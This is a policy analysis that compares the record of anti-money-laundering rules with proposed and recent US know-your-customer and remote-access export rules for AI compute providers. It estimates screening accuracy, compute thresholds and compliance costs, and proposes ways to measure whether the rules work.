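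Break-even calculations also treat the rules as a single package, but governments rarely have to choose between all of them and none. Suppose the rules cost $300 billion and prevent $400 billion of harm, but the last $100 billion of spending prevents only $20 billion. The rules as a whole are worth having, but cutting that last $100 billion would save a net $80 billion. Judge and Kashyap similarly propose that an extra dollar of public spending on enforcement should do about as much good in one part of the system as in another.

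### What governments assumed

New Zealand's government published a comparison of costs and benefits when it extended the rules to lawyers, accountants, estate agents and others, in a reform called Phase 2. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AML/CFT Phase 2 costs and benefits reports*, the extension would cost businesses NZ$0.8–1.1 billion over ten years and disrupt about NZ$1.7 billion of drug crime and fraud. The ministry concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs, especially when it included broader strategic benefits.

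That conclusion depends on what "disrupt" means. If disruption permanently prevented the crime, and each dollar of crime prevented were worth a dollar to society, the benefit would exceed the cost by NZ$0.6–0.9 billion. But a dealer who loses a shipment may order another. If half the disrupted crime resumed, the benefit would be NZ$0.85 billion, near the bottom of the cost range. The NZ$1.7 billion is also a forecast rather than a measurement of crime prevented.

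The cost estimate was initially up to NZ$1.6 billion. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice lowered it mainly because it expected fewer businesses to have to comply. Many dealers in expensive goods, for example, would probably stop accepting large cash payments. A jeweller who does this avoids the compliance cost but may lose honest customers, and an estimate of compliance costs wouldn't include those lost sales.

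The ministry also acknowledges in its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2017) that earlier decisions had limited the options it considered. Cabinet had agreed in June 2016 to go ahead with the second phase, aiming to pass it by July 2017, and had settled key parts of the policy in September 2016. The statement is dated March 2017, so it could help ministers with the details but came too late to help them decide whether to extend the rules.

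According to Transparency International New Zealand, a later review of the country's law put the regime's total cost at about NZ$260 million a year, of which the private sector paid NZ$246 million. The total is about NZ$50 (roughly €30) per resident, while Ferwerda's model implies €4.40. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Regulatory Impact Statement Addendum* describes further restrictions the government has since proposed, including a limit on the cash that businesses may accept for sending money abroad or converting it into cryptocurrency.

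British officials had even less information. The analysis attached to Britain's 1993 regulations covered only the costs and benefits to the firms that had to report, so it made no assumptions about crime. Ferwerda recounts that when the Treasury later wanted a similar estimate, it sent out 1,000 requests for information and got 60 responses, only one of which tried to estimate the costs. *An evaluation of money laundering policies*, an early attempt to weigh the British evidence, calls comparing costs and benefits notoriously difficult.

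### Grades for activity

FATF has been evaluating countries for decades, but its reviews have not filled this gap. Pol cites Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday, who argued in 2018 that the reviews bear little resemblance to evaluation as social scientists understand it, which is finding out how well a policy achieves its goals. They had heard privately that the people who drafted FATF's 2002 recommendations were told not to consider the costs.

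Levi and his colleagues examined the reviews FATF and its partners carried out between 2004 and 2012. Some cited a country's murder rate, although most murders have nothing to do with laundering. The review of Germany criticised it for having few suspicious transaction reports, about 7,000 a year compared with 210,000 in Britain. But German banks were supposed to investigate a suspicion before reporting it, while British banks reported at a much lower threshold. The reviewers had no evidence that the British approach caught more criminals.

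German reports then rose from 7,349 in 2008 to 24,054 in 2014, and bankers said the German FIU had complained to them about declining quality. This looks like Takáts's problem of too many reports, but caused by pressure from reviewers instead of fines. The researchers had no systematic information about why the reports increased, so the link is unproven.

In the round of reviews that began in 2014, FATF added grades for effectiveness. Assessors give a country one of four grades, from low to high, on each of eleven outcomes. These include whether banks carry out their duties, whether prosecutors pursue launderers and whether courts confiscate criminal assets. Pol objects that many "outcomes" are activities. A country could improve its grades by training bank staff and convicting more launderers even if drug dealers sold as much cocaine as before. The grades are more informative than a count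 of laws, since a country can pass a law and ignore it, but they don't measure how much crime the rules prevent.

The grades can also reward activity that does harm. Judge and Kashyap note that FATF's 2016 review praised American law enforcement partly for how many people it charged with laundering. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's research on the 1990s had found that American prosecutors often added laundering charges to minor drug cases, which led to much longer sentences. The public paid for the extra prison time, and the number of charges doesn't show whether that time prevented any crime.

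A country can rate well or badly depending on what is measured. FATF found in 2016 that the United States was doing reasonably well, with some serious gaps. In 2022, the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, ranked the United States as the worst offender in the world. Its ranking gives more weight to the ease of hiding who owns a company and to the dollar's role in international finance. Judge and Kashyap find the harsher ranking useful because it shows how secrecy about companies undermines American banks' checks. They also point out that FATF does not rank its forty recommendations by importance, and that many of the officials who represent countries at FATF are deeply involved in the system they assess.

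Judge and Kashyap think ordinary cost-benefit analysis will have limited value here because too many of the benefits are hard to quantify. They suggest that governments choose a measure for each main aim: fighting crime, fighting corruption, stopping terrorist finance and protecting the financial system. This would at least show which aim a government thought it was achieving. They acknowledge that governments still wouldn't know how much crime there would be without the rules.

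The American government doesn't yet track progress even against its own goals. The Treasury's 2024 strategy against illicit finance contains more than 120 benchmarks for federal agencies, but GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2025) found that the Treasury wasn't collecting the information needed to tell whether the agencies were meeting them. GAO recommended that it start, but the Treasury disagreed with the recommendation.

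The Justice Department has been more receptive to a related GAO recommendation that it work out how to produce government-wide data on the results of laundering investigations. In November 2024 the department said it was taking steps to do so. Such data could replace guesses about how many convictions and confiscations the system produces. If they also recorded which cases began with a bank's report, they could replace Ferwerda's crude adjustment.

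Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2019) ask why a system with so many deficiencies and such extensive costs doesn't fail. Part of the answer may be that there is no agreed measure of success, so nobody can show that the system has failed.

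## What the record implies for compute providers asked to enforce AI limits

Compute providers would have a big advantage over banks, because so few customers can afford enough chips to train a leading AI model that somebody could look closely at every suspicious one. But catching four in five offenders, which would be a good result for a bank, might not be enough for a provider, because the dangerous training runs it missed could include the most harmful one. In November 2026 the United States introduced a rule that pushes data centres in other countries to find out who is really using their chips, but it is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

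### From a proposal to a draft rule

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make compute providers check their customers much as banks do. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers and adjust it as technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would also need staff able to run the scheme and would have to persuade other countries to cooperate. Egan and Heim think the scheme would give governments more precise and flexible control over who develops the most advanced models, though they don't claim it would deal with every risk from AI.

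Heim and other researchers returned to the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which treats providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Besides security and record keeping, it covers three checks: verifying who the customer is, working out what kind of job the customer is running (workload classification), and adding up how much computing the customer has used (compute accounting).

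The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, put part of this into a 2024 draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. When it announced the draft, BIS pointed out that other industries already have similar duties.

Under the draft, American cloud providers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make sure foreign firms reselling their services did the same. They would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses they log in from. If the customer was a company, they would also have to identify anyone who owned 25% of it or had substantial control over it. A bank applies nearly the same ownership test to the car wash. Providers wouldn't have to verify Americans, so a foreign customer could try to pass as one, though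 providers would have to make reasonable efforts to check.

Providers would also have to tell BIS whenever a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS would define these models by technical conditions, such as the amount of compute used to train them. Providers would report the customer's details and the existence of the training run.

BIS estimated that the draft would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS had identified only 25 providers, and for the upper estimate it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't resell cloud computing. Even $171.7 million is about 3% of FinCEN's upper estimate for banks and credit unions, but BIS's list of costs includes little of the monitoring and investigation that banks spend so much on. BIS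 also assumed that identifying and verifying a customer would take 20 minutes, whereas GAO found that bank staff need more than an hour for a business account.

### The law in late 2026

BIS seems to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the draft. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The customer checks rest on a 2021 executive order and a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The President has extended that emergency to April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The reports on AI training rest on a 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the reporting half of the draft has lost its main legal basis.

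The government has instead turned to export controls, which already restrict sales of advanced chips to China. For years, BIS held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore often rent one in another country.

BIS narrowed the gap in May 2025 by warning foreign cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew they were training AI models for Chinese companies that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Mondaq, *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement*, 2025). National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster*, published around the same time, nonetheless predicted that no American export control would restrict cloud computing as such once BIS had repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

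BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made customer checks a condition for some direct sales. Since January, BIS has considered licences for certain chips bound for China case by case, but only if the seller meets this and other requirements, including safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

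Congress has been slower. The House voted 369–22 in January for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to chips as it regulates exports (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*), but the bill had not become law by mid-November. In June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to America's adversaries. Its sponsors say existing law stops providers from giving the government customers' content or records. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes one sponsor, John Moolenaar, as saying the bill would also require providers to verify their users' identities, although the article otherwise describes only voluntary reports.

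BIS didn't wait for Congress and put an interim rule on remote access into force on 19 November, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarizes. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, more than a set amount of computing power. A company counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The limit equals the full power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

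The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. A data centre in Malaysia that starts renting to a Chinese company may need permission even if it played no part in importing the chips. If a data centre can't or won't show who its customers are, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

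It isn't clear that BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale, a law firm, notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that support as evidence that BIS lacks the power.

### What a provider can see

A provider knows who pays and how, which chips the customer uses and for how long, and where the customer logs in from. It usually doesn't know what the work is for. If a biotech company rented 2,000 H100s for 60 days, the bill would be the same whether it was training a model to design vaccines or one to design viruses. The provider could learn more by inspecting the company's data and code, but the company may encrypt them, and few customers would want a provider that read their files.

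How much this matters depends on what the limit is. If a government limits the amount of compute that anyone may use to train a model, the provider can check some of it by arithmetic. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) at a precision common in training, which is 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. The biotech company has rented 2.88 million chip-hours, so the most it can have done is:

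2.88 million × 3.6 × 10^18 = about 10^25 operations

If the limit is 10^26 operations, the provider can rule out a violation on its own machines without looking at the data or the code. This is like a currency transaction report, which takes little work because the teller only has to count the money. But if the limit depends on what the computing is for, such as a ban on training models to design viruses, the provider has to judge whether a customer's explanation is true. A bank employee has to make the same kind of judgment when the car wash's explanation is that it has signed up a taxi firm.

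Developers could also get around a limit on quantity by splitting, as depositors do with the $10,000 threshold. A developer who wants to use 10^26 operations could rent about a tenth of that from each of nine or ten providers, and none of them would see anything unusual. This is harder than splitting cash deposits, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, and long distances slow them down. BIS's new rule partly addresses splitting by adding up data centres that share work "as a unified whole". But a provider can't see what its customer rents from a competitor, so somebody would have to collect the figures from every provider.

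The new rule limits how much compute companies from particular countries can use, so the hard part is finding out who the customer is. As in banking, customers can hide behind a shell company or a relative who opens the account. Exporters also face the problem of correspondent banking, where a bank has to worry about another bank's customers. An exporter has to know about the data centre's customers, who may be renting the chips out again or training models for somebody else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give firms the right to that information. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that a customer that was acceptable when the chips were installed may later use them differently.

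### Five violators among 10,000 customers

Suppose the world's compute providers have 10,000 large customers, and five of them are breaking the limits. Screening flags 80% of violators and 1% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented, like those for the bank.) It flags four violators and about 100 honest customers, so by the same formula as before, precision is:

4 ÷ 104 = 3.8%

That is as bad as at the invented bank, but it hardly matters here because the providers have only 104 alerts to review between them, compared with the bank's 20,780. If each review took one person a full week, two or three people could do them all in a year.

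Missed violators are a much bigger problem. If screening has an independent 80% chance of catching each of the five violators, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

Catching 80% of violators would be a good result for money laundering, because if every launderer does about the same harm, the bank has found 80% of the harm. But if AI limits exist because a single model could help someone start a pandemic, a compute provider that catches four out of five violators still leaves the fifth free to train a model and copy it. The screening has then prevented much less than 80% of the harm, and perhaps very little if one such model is enough to start a pandemic.

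| Violators flagged | Number missed, on average | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 41% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 23% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 5% |

Since there are few cases to review, providers could flag many more customers to catch more violators. Flagging 10% of honest customers instead of 1% would produce about 1,000 cases, enough to keep about 20 people busy for a year at a week per case. If this raised the detection rate to 95%, the chance of missing at least one violator would fall from 67% to 23%. Precision would fall below 0.5%, so the system would look much worse to anyone who judged it by its false alarms.

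Reviewers also have to identify violators correctly. If they recognize only 90% of the violators who reach them, the detection rate falls from 80% to 72%, and the chance of missing at least one violator rises to 81%.

Violators may also learn from each other. If all five use the same method, and there is a 20% chance that screening can't detect it, the chance of missing at least one is only 20%, but the chance of missing all five is also 20%, up from 0.03% when they acted independently. More screening of the same kind wouldn't help much against a shared method, so providers would need checks that fail in different ways. For example, a violator who fools the identity check might still be detected by how many chips he uses.

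### What 10^26 operations cost

The 2023 executive order used 10^26 operations as a provisional threshold for reporting on large AI models. If an H100 works at 40% of its maximum speed during training, which is a reasonable assumption but varies between runs, it does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes:

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) = about 69 million chip-hours

That is 10,000 chips running for more than nine months, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $174 million. Newer chips would need fewer hours, and a customer renting that many would probably get a discount.

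Very few customers can pay $170 million. If 10,000 of them did, they would spend $1.7 trillion in total, so the screening example must assume a much lower threshold. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, the government wouldn't need screening software, because it could send somebody to talk to every customer above the threshold.

That advantage won't last if better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The table assumes that this amount halves every year while the chips and their rental price stay the same. The last column shows how long the run would take on 750 H100s, roughly the limit in BIS's new rule.

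| | Operations needed | Chip-hours | Rent | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 69 million | $174 million | 10.6 years |
| After 3 years | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8.7 million | $22 million | 16 months |
| After 6 years | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 million | $2.7 million | 2 months |

If the government leaves the threshold where it is, it will miss more and more models that are as capable as today's best. If it lowers the threshold, as Egan and Heim's adjustable version would allow, it has to check many more customers. Suppose the number of customers grows from 10,000 to 100,000 and the number of violators from 5 to 50. About 1,040 cases would need review, which is still manageable. But screening that flags 80% of violators would miss ten on average and would almost never catch all 50. To keep the chance of missing at least one violator at 67%, screening would have to flag 97.8% of violators.

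The assumed rate could be wrong in either direction, and the newest dangerous capabilities may always need a lot of compute. A government that only wants to watch the most advanced developers can let the threshold rise, but one that wants to keep a particular capability away from everyone has to lower it, which will make its task more like a bank's.

### Which of banking's problems would return

Providers will probably report too much if, as in Takáts's "crying wolf" model, they face heavy penalties for missing a violator and none for reporting an honest customer. The penalties in the 2024 draft are one-sided in this way. BIS's examples of violations are all failures to check, certify or report, including failing to report a training run that the provider should have known about. Voluntary reporting under the Cloud Security Act would avoid this problem but might produce few reports, because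 a provider could lose business by reporting a customer to the government and would face no penalty for staying silent.

Overreporting does less damage here than in banking, because there are only about a hundred cases and officials could read ten times as many. Refusing customers may do more damage. Under the November rule, an exporter who can't find out who uses a data centre has good reason not to supply it, and the data centre has good reason to drop any customer who is hard to check. For example, a Malaysian hospital that uses AI to read X-rays might buy its computing through a local reseller. If the reseller won't disclose its other customers, the hospital may lose its service although nobody suspects it of anything, much as honest money transmitters lost their bank accounts.

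Firms may also apply the rules more crudely than the government does. Tom's Hardware reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* that Nvidia told data centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. That condition probably reflects an older rule that requires a licence if a Chinese company is the main user of a data centre's chips. But a data centre with 10,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's condition and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times what the new rule allows without a licence.

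Feedback is likely to be poor unless somebody plans for it. Under the 2024 draft, providers would tell BIS each year how often they had failed to verify a customer or refused to open an account, with a separate count for each. These counts measure activity, like a bank's number of SARs. BIS also planned to spend little itself. It estimated that reviewing 500 notifications would cost $409,200, although its own figures for staff, hours and wages multiply to just over $1 million. Even the higher figure would pay for only about five people.

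A bill to reward people who report chip smuggling would require more follow-up on their reports than banks' SARs receive. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to start investigating credible reports within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. Informants would receive 10–30% of any resulting fine. A bank that files a SAR gets neither updates nor a share. Because informants would be paid only for reports that led to fines, they would have less reason than banks to report harmless cases.

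Displacement is already happening. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Chinese companies began renting access to chips. *Безоблачно*, an article on the Russian site ServerNews that draws on the trade press, says ByteDance rented advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle and other companies used Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 restricted chips in Indonesia in a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

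The November rule was designed for cases like that of INF Tech, whose chips are more powerful than H100s and so exceed the limit at least three times over. But customers who can't rent chips may buy smuggled ones, and a developer that owns its chips has no provider to check it. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the smuggling bill, says reports have identified at least eight Chinese networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. That claim supports his own bill, but Tom's Hardware also reports that some of Nvidia's best chips were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

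As with laundering, enforcement can be useful even when it only displaces the activity. A smuggled chip costs more and comes without the maker's support, and a company that has to hide behind an intermediary may get fewer chips, later than it wanted. But a higher price deters only customers who value the compute at less than that price, and a government that wants a model for its army will pay much more than a company that wants a better chatbot.

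### What makes compute different

The small number of customers is an advantage only if the rules are limited to large ones, which is why Egan and Heim's scheme has a threshold. The 2024 draft would require American cloud providers to check the identity of every foreign customer, including those on free trials. A student in Brazil who rents a server for a website would have to prove who she is. This would make the providers' task much closer to that of banks, with millions of ordinary people to check and very few criminals among them.

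There are also fewer compute providers to try. Someone who wanted an anonymous company could expect an offer after about 12 emails. BIS says that four large firms dominate the American cloud market, and few firms anywhere could rent out 100,000 chips at once. If all of those firms refused a customer who needed that many, he would have no one else to ask. Supervisors could also station staff permanently at each large provider, which they could never do at 9,000 banks and credit unions. But a customer who needs only 750 chips has many more providers to choose from.

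Chips are also easier to count than money. A large data centre needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity, and its owner can't move it abroad as quickly as money. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, whereas there is no comparable record of how much criminal cash exists. Regulators can use these figures to find a large group of undeclared chips, but not to tell what the chips are being used for.

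The biggest disadvantage is that several of the largest providers are AI developers themselves. Google, for example, rents out chips and also trains its own Gemini models. Customer checks don't cover a provider's own training runs, which may be among the largest in the world. Any limit on training would need people outside the providers to check those runs separately.

A provider that develops AI also has reasons to be too strict with some customers. If a rival wants to rent 50,000 chips for three months, the provider could use a rule that lets it ask questions or delay the contract to learn the rival's plans or slow its work. On the other hand, an AI developer understands training runs much better than a bank employee understands how cocaine dealers operate. One solution would be for the provider to send its data to a government office and let officials there decide whether to refuse a rival.

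### How far a cost estimate can settle the argument

Sceptics have made several good points about the American proposals. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, supports the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argues that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some commenters on an earlier version told BIS that skilled attackers would know how to get past identity checks, and others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. The shell-company experiments support the first point, and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres shows that customers can move when they have a reason to.

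Advocates can reply that the checks can be useful without stopping skilled attackers. BIS wanted the records partly so that investigators could trace attackers, who often abandon one rented server for another before the police catch up. American investigators likewise use bank reports mainly to help with cases they already have. Even a false name can help if it comes with a real payment or internet address. The alternative to checking customers may be banning sales to whole countries, which would harm many more honest people.

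BIS didn't put a value on the benefits of its draft rule because it lacked the data. A break-even calculation can show how much the rule would have to achieve to justify its cost, but the answer varies widely with the assumed cost of the disaster it is meant to prevent. At BIS's upper cost estimate of $171.7 million a year, the rule would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.017 percentage points, or about 1 in 5,800. For a $1 billion disaster, it would have to reduce the chance by 17 percentage points.

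Someone who believes in the trillion-dollar disaster will find nearly any rule worthwhile, including one that barely works. That is a reason to be careful with the argument, because money spent on an ineffective rule isn't available for a good one. BIS's cost estimate also leaves out honest customers' loss of privacy and any business that American providers lose. If those providers lost $500 million a year in profits to foreign competitors, that alone would be about three times the compliance cost.

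### How to measure results from the start

Banks had been filing reports for decades before anyone used thousands of fake customers to test firms, and most American agencies still don't record what they do with the reports. With compute providers, governments could run such tests and record how agencies use the reports from the start, because there are so few cases.

Checking customers at random would be as little use to a compute provider as it is to a bank. In the example, an auditor who thoroughly investigated 100 of the roughly 9,900 unflagged customers would have about a 1% chance of finding the one violator among them. Finding few violations also wouldn't show that the screening worked.

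Test purchases would work much better. Investigators could pose as customers who ought to fail the checks, as researchers did with company providers and banks. Some could claim to represent a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent, for instance, or ask for 5,000 chips through a reseller. Others should pose as legitimate customers, to measure how often providers turn away honest ones. Investigators should assign these profiles at random and continue each test until the provider approves or refuses the account, whereas the bank experiment stopped at the first reply.

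The number of tests can be small. If a provider catches 14 out of 14 bad test customers, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 80% of customers like them. To be equally confident that it catches at least 95%, we would need it to catch 59 out of 59. Real violators may be cleverer than the testers, so these results would show only how well screening works against known tricks. Testers would have to add new cases, such as INF Tech's, as they came to light.

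Most tests could stop once the provider approved the account. Testing whether the provider notices what a customer does afterwards costs more, because somebody has to use the chips. Renting 2,000 chips for 60 days would cost about $7 million at $2.50 an hour per chip. A government could afford a few such tests, especially if the chips did useful work during them. Independent researchers would need legal permission, since lying to a provider about ownership might break the rules.

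The office that receives providers' reports should number each report and record what happened to it, including whether anyone read it, whether the customer turned out to be honest, and what the provider got wrong. With about a hundred cases a year, one person could keep this record. The office should tell the provider the result unless doing so would endanger an investigation. Without these results, the provider, like a bank, can only train its software on its own past suspicions.

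Deterrence will be harder to measure, but prices could help. If a Chinese company has to pay $4 for a chip-hour that costs others $2.50, the rules and the risks of evading them have made compute 60% more expensive for it. This markup is easier to interpret than a launderer's fee, because the same chip has an open market price. Governments could also introduce new duties at different times in different countries, so that researchers could compare the countries and see whether Chinese customers had merely moved between them.

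The November rule applies worldwide, so it offers no such comparison for remote access. But its separate licence requirement for chip shipments covers only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though BIS may add other countries later. Comparing those countries with their neighbours requires someone to record shipments and rental prices in the neighbouring countries now. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and existing data centres have until mid-February to get their licences, so there is a little time to collect those figures before the rule takes full effect.
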